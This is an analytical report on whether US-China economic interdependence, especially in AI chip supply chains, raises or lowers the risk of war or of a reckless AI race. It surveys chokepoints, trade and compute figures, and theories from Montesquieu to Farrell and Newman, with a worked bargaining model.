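# Does economic interdependence between great powers lower or raise the risk of catastrophe from advanced technology?

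## What the question is, and who depends on whom

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats the other as its chief rival. Both have nuclear weapons. They also buy much of what they need to build their AI systems from each other and from the same few suppliers in other countries. Scholars of international politics have argued for well over a century about whether such ties make war between states more or less likely. A newer worry is that two rivals who never fight might still rush each other into building advanced technology that neither can control.

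One hopeful view is that economic interdependence deters conflict much as nuclear weapons did in the Cold War, when neither superpower dared attack because neither could survive the reply. Xu (2026), in *Managing Sino-American interdependence*, sees a milder version of this today, which he calls "mutually assured economic pain". If Washington or Beijing tried to cripple the other by cutting supply chains, it would also hurt its own firms, consumers and financial markets. Xu, a senior fellow at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, grants that the analogy is loose and raises a case that doesn't fit it. Russia invaded Ukraine even though it traded energy with Europe on a huge scale. Xu thinks this trade didn't prevent the war because it was concentrated in a single sector, lopsided, and easy to turn into a weapon once relations soured. If he is right, how much two rivals trade matters less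 than what they trade and which of them could do without it.

### Terms, and two routes to catastrophe

A great power is a state able to fight any other state and to shape the rules of international politics. Today the great powers are chiefly the United States and China. Two economies are interdependent when each would lose heavily if trade, investment or supply between them stopped. If one would lose much more than the other, the dependence is asymmetric, and the side with less to lose has leverage.

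In this report, a catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or takes away humanity's control over its future. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output. That would be a worse economic shock than the financial crisis of 2007–09 or the Covid-19 pandemic, but the war would not be a catastrophe in this sense unless the fighting spread or escalated.

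Such an event could come about through war or through a race to develop the most capable systems. The two states might fight, most plausibly over Taiwan, and the fighting might escalate to nuclear weapons or whatever weapons AI has by then made possible. A race could lead to catastrophe without any fighting. If each side fears that the other will reach the most capable systems first, each has a reason to skimp on testing and safeguards, since time spent on them could let the rival get ahead. Eventually someone releases a system that has a fault nobody took the time to find, slips out of its makers' control, or can be used by a third party for mass killing.

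The war route and the race route can feed each other. A government that thinks its rival is close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, may be tempted to attack while it still can. A war would also give both sides strong reasons to drop their remaining safeguards. But a policy that helps on one route may do damage on the other. A ban on selling advanced AI chips to China may well help on the race route by slowing Chinese developers and giving American developers a lead, some of which they could use for testing. The same ban may increase the risk of war. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, argue that restrictions push China to replace foreign technology with its own, and that the less China needs from the chip network around Taiwan, the less it loses by attacking the island. They accept that such controls gain time for military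 and technical advantage, but it is a further assumption that anyone would use that time for safety.

### How an AI chip is made, and who holds each step

AI chips are the advanced processors on which developers train and run large AI systems, and nobody makes one alone. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the wider AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, from helium to data centres, and find that the United States and China hold multiple positions in most or all of the layers. But a country can have firms in every layer and still lack one machine that the rest of its industry needs to operate, so each step has to be examined separately.

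Chipmaking starts with design, in which engineers at a firm such as Nvidia describe the circuit in code. Specialised software then turns the code into a layout of billions of transistors and checks that it will work. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, sell about 75% of this software, according to The Machine Behind AI, an online guide to the industry. Pham and Scholten describe the field as overwhelmingly American. A designer cannot easily change supplier, because the software has to match a particular factory's production process and switching means months of new checks.

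The next step is lithography, which uses light to print the layout onto a disc of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells EUV machines. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts ASML's revenue that year at $27.5 billion, about a fifth of the market for chipmaking equipment. Three of the next four suppliers (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) are American, and the fourth, Tokyo Electron, is Japanese. ASML has its own chokepoints, since its machines use light sources from TRUMPF and optics from Zeiss, both German companies.

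The light acts on a photoresist, a coating that changes where light strikes it, which lets the factory etch the pattern into the silicon. closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), a market analysis and a less solid source than most cited here, puts Japanese firms' share of photoresists at more than 90%.

Fabrication takes place in foundries, factories that make chips to other firms' designs. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took a record 72.5% of this market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) put South Korea's Samsung at 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, at 5.4% and closing the gap. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) gives Taiwan as a whole more than 78%. Tung is Taiwan's representative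 in Singapore and has an interest in stressing its importance, but his figure is consistent with the others. These shares cover the whole foundry market, including cheap chips for cars and washing machines. Production of the most advanced chips is even more concentrated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all the computing power behind notable AI models comes from a single Taiwanese foundry.

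A processor is of little use to an AI developer without very fast memory attached. South Korean firms make about 88% of that memory, and Taiwanese firms do about 75% of the advanced packaging that joins the pieces into one unit, again by closelooknet's count. The packaging figure may be too low for AI chips. Nearly all the advanced ones are packaged in Taiwan, which is why researchers can track them through customs records.

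China's strength lies at the two ends of the chip supply chain, in rare earths and circuit boards. Rare earths are metals used in polishing powders, magnets and other supplies for chip factories. China has some 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, and supplies a little over 5% of all the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use. Even that small share matters if it includes things that nobody else can supply. Circuit boards are what finished chips sit on. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) warns that Chinese boards reach America inside electronics from all over the world, and that simpler Chinese chips may do the same if China's new factories drive competitors out of business.

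Much of the dependence between the great powers runs through third countries. China needs Dutch machines for lithography, and the United States needs Taiwanese factories for chip fabrication. The United States can use much of its leverage over Chinese chipmaking only if the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan cooperate.

What it means for a country to "hold" a step is also unclear. Liu and Turobov distinguish where a firm has its headquarters from where the work happens. Swiss companies, for example, supply nine elements of the AI chain, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Hosting either the headquarters or the work does not by itself give a government control. TSMC is building factories in the United States that will be owned by a Taiwanese company and equipped with Dutch machines.

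### Trade and computing power

Direct trade between the United States and China is smaller than the talk about it suggests. The American goods deficit with China was $41.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $14 billion a month, according to TrendForce's *United States* (2026), a data page that draws on official statistics. The American goods deficit with the whole world was about $102 billion in June and $119.6 billion in July, according to the U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services* (2026). China ran a surplus of $938 billion with the world between January and September, and its exports in September were 36.3% higher than a year before, according to the Associated Press' *China's trade surplus hits $938 billion for Jan-Sep* (2026). China therefore accounts for roughly 14% of America's goods deficit, and America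 for roughly 13% of China's surplus.

Political tension explains part of this. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, estimate that worsening relations between countries over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade at risk worldwide, half of it between the United States and China. But some of the trade missing from the direct figures has only been rerouted. TrendForce notes a shift of supply chains toward Southeast Asia and Mexico, and a server from Mexico counts as Mexican even if it contains a Chinese circuit board. Trade balances are also a poor measure of dependence. A country can have balanced trade with a partner while selling it soybeans and buying from it something its car factories need and cannot get elsewhere.

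Computing power is more lopsided. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The gap is growing. The American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

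Other published percentages for China are easy to confuse because they measure different things. Epoch AI reported that China had 15% of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters in May 2025, and the United States about three-quarters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) measures chip ownership instead, and finds that Chinese companies had just over 5% at the end of 2025. That count leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is roughly a third of all China's computing power, and including it would raise the 5% to about 7.5%. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) advise treating such figures for China as lower bounds, since China discloses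 little about its computing infrastructure. Even on the measure that gives China the largest share, the United States has several times as much computing power.

### Sensitivity and vulnerability

Trade figures alone do not settle who depends on whom. In the 1970s the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished two kinds of dependence. Sensitivity is how much a cut-off hurts at first, before anyone has had time to react. Vulnerability is how much it still hurts after the country has adjusted by finding other suppliers, redesigning the product or building its own factory. A country is very sensitive but hardly vulnerable if a cut-off stops its factories immediately but it can buy the same part elsewhere within a year.

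*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, illustrates the difference by modeling a sudden and complete break in the chip trade. In the model, American firms lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. This loss is an example of sensitivity, and it falls on the seller. South Korean firms gain about $21 billion, European firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion, Japanese firms $12 billion and Chinese firms $9 billion. These gains total $71 billion, so other sellers pick up nearly all of the business the Americans lose. Long wants export controls kept to a minimum, and the calculation supports that position, but the pattern is plausible for ordinary chips, which many firms can make.

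It is much less plausible at the chokepoints, the steps that one firm or country controls and others cannot soon replace. ASML is the only seller of EUV machines, and Pham and Scholten cite assessments that put a working Chinese version no earlier than 2030. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. China is vulnerable here because the restrictions still constrain it after years of adjustment and a great deal of state spending.

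Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply as the United States. The estimate traces chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. These tables describe the economy before the shock, so the figure is probably closer to a measure of sensitivity. It also covers only chips, which are not America's weak point. Setser, in *Weaponizing Interdependence*, weighs access to the American consumer market against China's hold on critical minerals, and observes that Chinese controls on rare earths helped make Washington retreat on tariffs in 2025. China did not use its large holdings of American government bonds to apply pressure, which Setser takes as a sign that finance is harder to turn into leverage than people assume. Other buyers can take the bonds if China sells them, but a country cut off from China's refined rare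 earths may have no other supplier for years.

Leverage over a rival comes mainly from the rival's vulnerability, because a threat is weak if the rival can wait it out. But vulnerability is also what governments most want to escape, and their efforts to do so can make matters worse.

### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz used the term "security dilemma" to describe how states can end up in an arms race that neither wants. One state arms because it feels unsafe. Its neighbour cannot be sure that the arms are for defence, so it feels less safe and arms too. Both end up poorer and in more danger. Robert Jervis later added that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI meets the second condition, because a data centre used to design medicines can also be used to plan cyberattacks,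 and the two uses look the same from outside. A government that cannot see what its rival is doing, and cannot trust a promise to go slowly, has reason to go fast, so the race route can begin even between cautious governments.

Pham and Scholten apply the idea to supply chains. The United States has set aside more than $50 billion under its CHIPS and Science Act to build advanced factories at home, so that it would still have chips if war came to Taiwan. China is spending heavily on its own industry so that no embargo can stop it. Each step is sensible on its own, but together they leave both sides with less to lose from a break, and on this account the prospect of loss was what held them back.

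In Herz's trap the harm comes through fear, but in their version it would come even if neither side were afraid, because a restraint had gone. Their version therefore depends on the claim, which many scholars dispute, that the prospect of losing trade restrains great powers. If it does not, a country that makes its own chips loses some money but is no less safe.

### Four views

People interpret the same facts differently depending on what they believe about that claim. China's exposure to a chip embargo might give Beijing a reason to keep the peace, or a grievance that pushes it toward war. The oldest of the four main views, the commercial peace, is that trade makes war less likely because fighting would destroy gains that both sides want to keep. On the coercion view, dependence gives each side leverage over the other, and states put under that pressure will retaliate, arm or seize what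 they need. The political scientist Dale Copeland's trade expectations view is that dependence keeps a state peaceful while its leaders expect to keep getting the goods and markets they need, but makes it dangerous once they stop expecting this. The fourth view, which applies mostly to the race route, is that trade itself adds to the danger because it puts the chips, tools and knowledge behind a dangerous technology into more hands sooner, whether or not it also keeps the peace.

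## The case that trade restrains rivals

The idea of a commercial peace began with the French jurist Montesquieu. He wrote in *About The Laws in The Relation that they have with Commerce*, a book of his *Spirit of the Laws* (1748), that commerce naturally inclines nations to peace. He reasoned that two nations that trade come to depend on each other, because one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. He was less hopeful about individuals, because he thought that although trade softens barbarous manners, people who care about nothing else will do even a small kindness only for money.

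Immanuel Kant took up the idea in 1795 in the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, where he wrote that the spirit of commerce "is incompatible with war" and sooner or later takes hold in every state. He argued that governments depend on money more than on almost anything else, so they promote peace, and mediate where war threatens, without any moral motive. But he did not rely on commerce alone to secure peace, and also wanted republican government and a federation of states. He thought the tendency toward peace was too uncertain to predict the future from, but strong enough to make working for peace a duty.

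### What Angell claimed

In *The Great Illusion*, the English-born writer Norman Angell (1909) argued that conquest does not pay. People who think this tradition naive usually cite him as having declared war impossible a few years before 1914, but in a later preface he described his thesis as "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile". *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, contains a milder version of this misreading, in which he claims that interdependence had made war between great powers too costly to pursue.

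He was attacking a belief he found all over Britain and Germany, that a nation's prosperity depends on its military power. If Germany conquered Britain, he argued, it could destroy British trade only by destroying the people who carried it on, who were also customers for German goods. If it seized British shares, ships or mines, it would wreck a credit system on which German firms also relied, and lose more than it took. If it annexed the country but left property alone, British merchants would still compete with German ones, now from inside the German customs border.

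Angell's best example was Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had taken from France in 1871. A critic in the *Daily Mail* valued the province at $330 million in cash and counted this as Germany's gain. Angell replied that the inhabitants still owned that wealth. They paid the imperial treasury about $5.6 million a year, at the same rate per head as the Prussians, and holding the province cost Germany more than that. He wrote that Londoners would be no richer if London annexed the county of Hertford.

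Angell also relied on bond prices, which are weaker evidence. Belgium's 3% bonds stood at 96 and Germany's at 82, so investors accepted a return of about 3.1% from Belgium, which had almost no military power, but wanted nearly 3.7% from Germany, which had an army of two million. He took this as proof that wealth is safe without an army, and called it the difference between a safe investment and a speculative one. Half a percentage point is a small difference to support that conclusion. Small states also spent less on arms, as he acknowledged, and lenders may simply have preferred governments with lower expenses.

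When war broke out in the Balkans in 1912, Winston Churchill and many newspapers treated it as a refutation of Angell's argument that the benefits of war were an illusion. In *Peace Theories and the Balkan War*, Angell (1912) replied that he had never claimed war was unlikely. Its likelihood, he said, depended on whether the parties were wise or foolish.

The outbreak of war in 1914 therefore doesn't refute Angell. But leaders who wrongly believe that conquest pays will fight anyway, so the facts he collected restrain only governments that accept them. He was trying to change European opinion, and had no reason to expect peace if he failed.

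### Lost trade as a cost of war

Angell was mostly concerned with what a conqueror gains, but the usual argument today is about what both sides lose. War interrupts trade, so a state that trades heavily with its rival gives up more by fighting it. Economists call this loss the opportunity cost of war.

War usually interrupts trade. Thoenig's (2024) survey, *Trade in the shadow of war*, reports an estimate by Glick and Taylor that, in wars from 1870 to 1997, trade between the warring states fell by 85% and their trade with neutrals by 12%, and that recovery took about ten years. A study of the years after 1950, which also counted smaller clashes, found that trade between opponents fell by 38%. Some trade continues even during serious fighting. Russia took 25.7% of Ukraine's exports in 2012 and 9.9% in 2016, two years after their conflict began, but it was still Ukraine's largest trading partner.

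Leaders may not care about lost trade when they are also contemplating mass death. Glick and Taylor put the cost of the Second World War, for the average country that fought in it, at 6.6% of permanent income, and the cost of lost trade at 2.5%. Thoenig concludes that lost trade raised the cost of the war by roughly a third. Lost trade would add proportionally far less to the cost of a nuclear war. Trade can thus add little to what already deters two nuclear powers from a war that both expect to go nuclear. It could matter more to a government that believes, perhaps wrongly, that it can keep the fighting limited.

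Even a very large volume of trade does little to restrain a state that could soon replace its rival's goods, because restraint depends on what Keohane and Nye call vulnerability.

### A bargaining model

States fought costly wars long before they had much trade to lose. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. Suppose two states can divide $100 between them, or pay $20 each to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. War is then worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If lost trade adds $10 to each side's costs, war is worth only $20 and the range of acceptable splits widens. But acceptable splits existed before trade was added, so two rational states that knew each other's costs would settle with or without it. Trade can lower the risk of war only if something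 else is keeping them from a deal.

Fearon, a political scientist, finds two such obstacles. A state may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Or it may know things about its own strength or will to fight that its rival doesn't, and have reason to bluff about them. The model below uses this kind of private information. It is a simple version of one in Fearon's appendix, with trade added.

States A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A demands a share x. B can accept and keep 1 − x, or fight, in which case each side wins the whole prize with probability 0.5. Whoever wins the war, A loses k plus trade worth t_A, and B loses c plus trade worth t_B. B knows c, but A knows only that it lies between 0 and C and thinks every value in that range is equally likely.

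B expects 0.5 − c − t_B from fighting, and fights if this is more than 1 − x. That happens when c is less than x − 0.5 − t_B, so the chance of war is

(x − 0.5 − t_B) / C

A has to weigh two things. A larger demand brings in more if B gives way, but it also makes B more likely to fight. A's expected payoff is x times the chance of peace, plus 0.5 − k − t_A times the chance of war. Setting the derivative with respect to x equal to zero gives A's best demand:

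x = 0.5 + (C − k − t_A + t_B) / 2

Putting this demand back into the chance of war gives

(C − k − t_A − t_B) / (2C)

Polachek and Xiang (2008), in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War*, derive the same formula with C set to 1. Once k and the trade losses together reach C, A does best by making a demand that B is sure to accept, so the chance of war is zero.

If C is 0.4 and k is 0.1, the chance of war without trade is 37.5%. If war would cost the two states a combined 0.1 in lost trade, the chance falls to 25%, whichever of them bears the loss.

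| Who would bear the trade loss | t_A | t_B | A's demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no trade) | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 37.5% |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 25% |
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.60 | 25% |
| Both equally | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 25% |

The settlement, however, depends heavily on who would bear the trade loss. If the whole loss would fall on B, A can press harder, and B keeps only 0.30 of the prize. If it would fall on A, A has more reason for caution, and B keeps 0.40. A's demand shifts by half the difference between the two sides' trade losses. Thoenig finds the same shift in a model where the leaders can choose any procedure for their talks, so it doesn't depend on A being able to make a single final demand.

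The same trade can therefore make war less likely and let one side dictate terms to the other. Setser's account of 2025, when Chinese controls on rare earths helped bring about an American retreat on tariffs, fits this pattern. The government that has to give way will object, though someone who wants only to avoid war may not mind which side does.

### Does A simply ask for more?

Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), however, argued in *Investing in the Peace* that bargaining cancels the deterrent effect of lost trade. If B has more to lose from war, A raises its demand by the same amount, and B is as likely to refuse as before. With the numbers above, if B bore the whole loss of trade, A would demand 0.75 and the chance of war would stay at 37.5%.

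Polachek and Xiang point out that A would be making a mistake by demanding 0.75. It expects about 0.619 from that demand and 0.625 from demanding 0.70, because the larger share doesn't make up for the greater risk of war. They find the same mistake in the original paper's example, a dispute over $100 in which war costs A $20 and costs B anything up to $40. Gartzke and colleagues have A offer B $30 when there is no trade and $20 when peace brings each side a further $10 from trade, which leaves the risk of war at 50% in both cases. But A does best to offer $40 both times, which makes the risk 25% without trade and zero with it.

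I think that settles the mathematics, but the effect may be fragile. With the table's numbers, A loses only about 1% of its expected payoff by making the greedier demand, so a government that misjudged its interests by that much would cancel the whole benefit of trade. The mistake costs more in the dollar example, where A expects $70 from the right offer and $60 from the wrong one. How much trade reduces the risk in practice is an empirical question. CSIS reports a recent estimate that doubling trade between two countries lowers their risk of armed conflict by about 30%.

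### Signalling without force

Gartzke and colleagues had another explanation for why trading states fight less. In the model, state A misjudges state B because it can't tell whether B is determined to fight or would give way. B could announce that it will fight, but it would say the same if it were bluffing, so A learns nothing. German leaders discounted Russian warnings in July 1914 for this reason. To be believed, B has to do something that a less determined state would not want to do.

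A state can show a rival that it is willing to fight by cutting off trade between them. Without economic ties, it has few ways to show this short of moving troops. Suppose state A is about to make a demand of state B, and B must first decide whether to break off trade. If B would rather fight than accept a poor offer, it expects to lose the trade anyway and gives up little by ending it now. If B is unwilling to fight, it would rather accept the poor offer and keep the trade. A can therefore infer from a break that B is serious, and makes a better offer. The two states then avoid a war they might have fought if A had misjudged B's willingness to fight.

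For an economic tie to help states show resolve, governments must be able to interrupt it, and the break must hurt both sides. Gartzke and colleagues compare a state that harms only itself to a man who cuts off his own limb to show his resolve and then has to bargain with an uninjured opponent. They think capital markets work better for this than trade in goods, because political risk scares off investors, while merchants often keep trading with the enemy. Montesquieu had similarly observed that rulers had to govern more wisely because traders could send their wealth abroad without leaving a trace.

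Two historical cases suggest that financial ties can restrain governments in a crisis. In 1911 France sent troops to Fez, in Morocco, and Germany demanded compensation. When talks broke down, France and Britain began to withdraw funds from German banks. This put at risk a gold standard that all three countries valued, and Germany gave way in November. In 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt to take back the Suez Canal. The United States started selling pounds on 5 November and threatened to block Britain's access to International Monetary Fund reserves, and Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day.

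Suez looks to me more like coercion than signalling. A signal is informative only if sending it hurts the sender, but the sales of sterling hurt Britain far more than the United States, and Britain stopped because it could not afford to go on. The statistical support is also indirect. Gartzke and colleagues had no data on signals, so they inferred them from the rarity of military disputes between states with close financial ties. Kim (2013) comes closer to a test, finding that a target is less likely to respond with force when the state that starts the dispute depends more on trade with it, as one would expect if targets take a challenger more seriously when it has more to lose.

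Polachek and Xiang add that breaking off trade can serve as a signal only because losing trade is costly. The signalling explanation therefore relies on opportunity cost and gives no reason to dismiss it. Still, the two explanations lead to different readings of an economic dispute. Gartzke and colleagues cite earlier work in which economically open states had fewer military conflicts with each other but more conflicts of other kinds. If signalling keeps the peace, tariffs and export controls between Washington and Beijing may be a substitute for military conflict. But neither government can cut the same tie twice, so each cut leaves fewer ways to signal in the next crisis.

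### Whether conquest still pays

The political scientist Stephen Brooks made a modern version of Angell's claim in *Producing Security* (2005). He argued that multinational firms have spread production over so many countries that a conqueror would capture only fragments of it. According to Demir (2023), in *How Economic Interdependence Shapes International Security*, the parts of an iPhone come from more than 50 countries, and the more than two million parts of a Boeing 787 come from 75. An army that seized one factory in such a chain would still need foreign suppliers and customers to run it at a profit.

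The bargaining model shows why the details matter here. Suppose the prize is simply worth less than people imagine, however a state comes by it, as Angell said of Alsace-Lorraine. This does surprisingly little for peace. The value of the prize does not appear in Polachek and Xiang's formula, because what limits A's demand is how much B will concede to avoid a war. A smaller prize lowers the risk only once it is so small that A is already asking for all of it. (It may also make A less inclined to start a dispute, but the model begins with the dispute under way.)

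War is less likely if fighting damages the prize. Suppose any war would destroy a fifth of the prize's value. Each side wins half the time, so each expects to lose a further 0.1, and the chance of war without trade falls from 37.5% to 12.5%. Brooks's argument is of this kind, since a supply chain is worth much more to a government that trades with it than to one that has broken it. Angell's point that looting destroys credit is another example.

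The main reply is Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), which examined twentieth-century occupations of industrial societies, including Nazi rule in western Europe and Soviet rule in the east. It found that ruthless occupiers had extracted a great deal, because industrial societies produce more for an occupier to take and repression can keep most people at work. Angell had assumed that a conqueror would respect property, as Germany largely did in Alsace. These occupiers did not, and the collapse of credit that he predicted did not stop them from profiting.

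Liberman's evidence shows that Angell's claim was too general. It bears less on Brooks's, because most of the cases date from before firms had spread production so widely. An occupier can force coal miners to dig, but it would have more trouble forcing a foreign company to send spare parts. Fearon notes that territory can also be worth taking because it improves a state's chances in the next war, even if it never earns anything.

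### What the model leaves out

The model treats each state as a single person who suffers all the losses from a war, an assumption Fearon also makes explicitly. Real leaders may keep their jobs and fortunes while other people lose theirs. Suppose the whole trade loss of 0.1 would fall on A, but A's leader feels only half of what the country would suffer. The chance of war rises from 25% back to 37.5%, the same as without trade. Thoenig, citing Jackson and Morelli, notes that his own model also omits this kind of bias among leaders. Kant's republics were meant to address this problem by giving a say to the people who would suffer the losses.

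The balance of power is also fixed in the model. Suppose A expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.5 to 0.2 over the next decade. B could promise not to exploit its new strength, but nobody could enforce the promise. If A waits, it could lose about 0.3 of the prize. If it fights now, it loses 0.2, even if it bears the entire trade loss, so A may prefer to attack unless B can compensate it in advance. Fearon suspects that such fears rarely cause wars on their own and do more harm by making a government more willing to gamble. The temptation to attack a rival that is close to superintelligence comes from the same kind of fear, and it isn't clear that any realistic amount of trade would outweigh it.

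Countries can go to war for goals that are not economic, such as prestige or national unity. Thoenig accounts for such goals by asking what share of its consumption a country would sacrifice for peace or for war. If a people and its leaders would give up 5% of their consumption to fight, a 5% loss from disrupted trade would not deter them. The other side cannot always buy them off. Princes once sold and partitioned land freely, and the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, but Fearon observes that nationalism has since made such bargains much harder for leaders to strike.

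Finally, the argument is only about war, and it gives no direct reason to think that trade slows a race to build dangerous technology. The two states in the model lose trade only if they fight, and they can race for years while still trading. A secretive race could even undo some of trade's benefit. If new weapons made A less certain what a war would cost B, so that C rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance of war would rise from 25% back to 37.5% with the trade losses unchanged.

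## The case that dependence breeds coercion and conflict

A government can stop trade with a rival, or threaten to, to get its way on another issue without going to war. Realists therefore see dependence on a rival as dangerous. They hold that states must put security first because no higher authority will protect them, so they expect a government to exploit other states' dependence and struggle to escape its own.

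Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) explains where this power comes from. Every government controls its own borders, so it can cut off trade with another country at any time. The threat is strongest when the other country gains a lot from the trade and would struggle to replace it. Hirschman argued that the gains Montesquieu expected to bind nations together also give one nation power over another. His main example was Nazi Germany, which bought farm produce from its smaller neighbours to the south-east. By 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but these made up less than 2% of German imports. Germany could stop buying Bulgarian tobacco with little harm to itself, while Bulgaria had no other customer that large.

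Harvard University's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes how the economists David Yang and Ernest Liu recently tried to measure this kind of power. They compare how much two countries import from each other, giving more weight to goods that are hard to replace. They find that China has outsized power over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. Because their measure counts imports, it captures little of the power the United States gets from being a customer that exporters need. Trump's tariffs exploited that power.

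### Friction and the fear of a cut-off

Hirschman described deliberate pressure, but close ties can also cause unintended trouble. Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), argued that contact between states helps them understand each other but also gives them more to quarrel about. When two economies are closely tied, a decision that one government considers domestic affects people in the other country, and their government tries to control that decision. China's subsidies for electric cars are a current example. Beijing regards them as its own industrial policy, while Washington and Brussels see them as a threat to their carmakers.

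Waltz offers little support for the claim that trade causes wars, though, because he considered interdependence a weak influence toward either war or peace. Soviet planners had made factories across their country rely on one another far more than separate states ever do, yet the Soviet Union still fell apart, as did Yugoslavia. Waltz suspected that trade flourishes where people already expect peace, which would make it more a result of peace than a cause.

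Mearsheimer argued in *Back to the Future* (1990) that interdependence is as likely to lead to conflict as to cooperation. He thought the theory that trade brings peace wrongly assumes that states want prosperity above all. A state has to survive before it can prosper, so leaders put security first when the two goals clash. They care less about whether both sides gain from a deal than about who gains more, since a rival could turn the larger gain into military strength. States that rely on others for vital goods also fear losing access to them in a crisis. Some will try to take control of the source, which brings them into conflict with its owner or its other customers.

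Mearsheimer expected the end of the Cold War to bring back old rivalries in Europe. Western European states have since tied their economies much more closely together without fighting. This counts against him, though not decisively, because he assumed that American forces would leave, and they stayed.

In *Can China Rise Peacefully?* (The National Interest, 2014), Mearsheimer accepts that interdependence may sometimes help prevent war, but points out that enemies often keep trading while they fight. If so, a state has less reason to fear being cut off, which weakens his own argument about supplies.

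### How a network becomes a weapon

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that many global networks have become more lopsided over time, whereas Keohane and Nye expected lopsided economic networks to even out as new centres grew up. A network here is a set of nodes, such as banks, connected by ties, such as the messages banks send one another. In most large networks, a few nodes, called hubs, have far more ties than the rest.

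Hubs form without anyone planning them. A newcomer usually joins the service that most people already use, because it lets them reach more people. The provider saves money by sending everything through one centre, and the firms at the centre learn from the traffic and improve faster than their competitors. Once a hub is established, a challenger must offer a better service and persuade many users to switch at about the same time.

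Governments have used SWIFT, the Belgian-based hub through which banks send each other payment instructions, both to gather information and to shut others out. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions, which made it very hard for them to do business abroad. This is the chokepoint effect, in which a government limits or punishes other people's use of a hub.

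To exploit a hub, a government needs legal authority over it and institutions that can use that authority. The United States can fully exploit SWIFT only when its European allies agree. It could gather information from the internet without their agreement because so much traffic passed through American companies, but according to Farrell and Newman, it had no domestic institutions that would let it cut other countries off from the internet.

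Farrell and Newman's theory fits chips better than rare earths. The chip industry has the hubs and lock-in they describe, and Washington can regulate foreign factories because they use American software and tools. Rare earths are commodities, and the theory excludes commodities that have many sellers and need no shared infrastructure. China's leverage comes from the small number of refiners outside its borders. But governments can use either kind of chokepoint in the same way, and China has copied the legal methods that Washington developed for chips.

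### Tariffs, rare earths and the truce

Donald Trump imposed tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, and China retaliated with tariffs that hit American farmers especially hard. The two governments agreed in January 2020 to stop escalating, but most of the tariffs stayed. In the spring of 2025, Trump raised the new American tariffs in steps to 145% and China raised its own to 125%, rates that make most trade unprofitable.

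In April 2025 China also began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford briefly closed a plant in Chicago. Chinese officials asked foreign applicants for details of their production and customers, so the licences gave Beijing information as well as control. In May the United States and China agreed to cut their new tariffs to 30% and 10% respectively.

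In late September, Washington extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China responded with rules that also applied to goods made abroad. A German magnet maker, for example, would have needed a Chinese licence to ship a magnet to America if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value. Chinese officials would also have reviewed, case by case, sales for making advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign goods that contain American technology.

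China's export controls on rare-earth magnets were a serious threat. Porter (2026), in *The trade war with China is not over*, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that losing Chinese magnets would cost the American and European economies about $1.5 trillion a year. China earns only a few billion dollars a year from exporting them. By the standard of Gartzke and colleagues, the controls are a poor signal of resolve because they cost China little, but they are a very good instrument of coercion.

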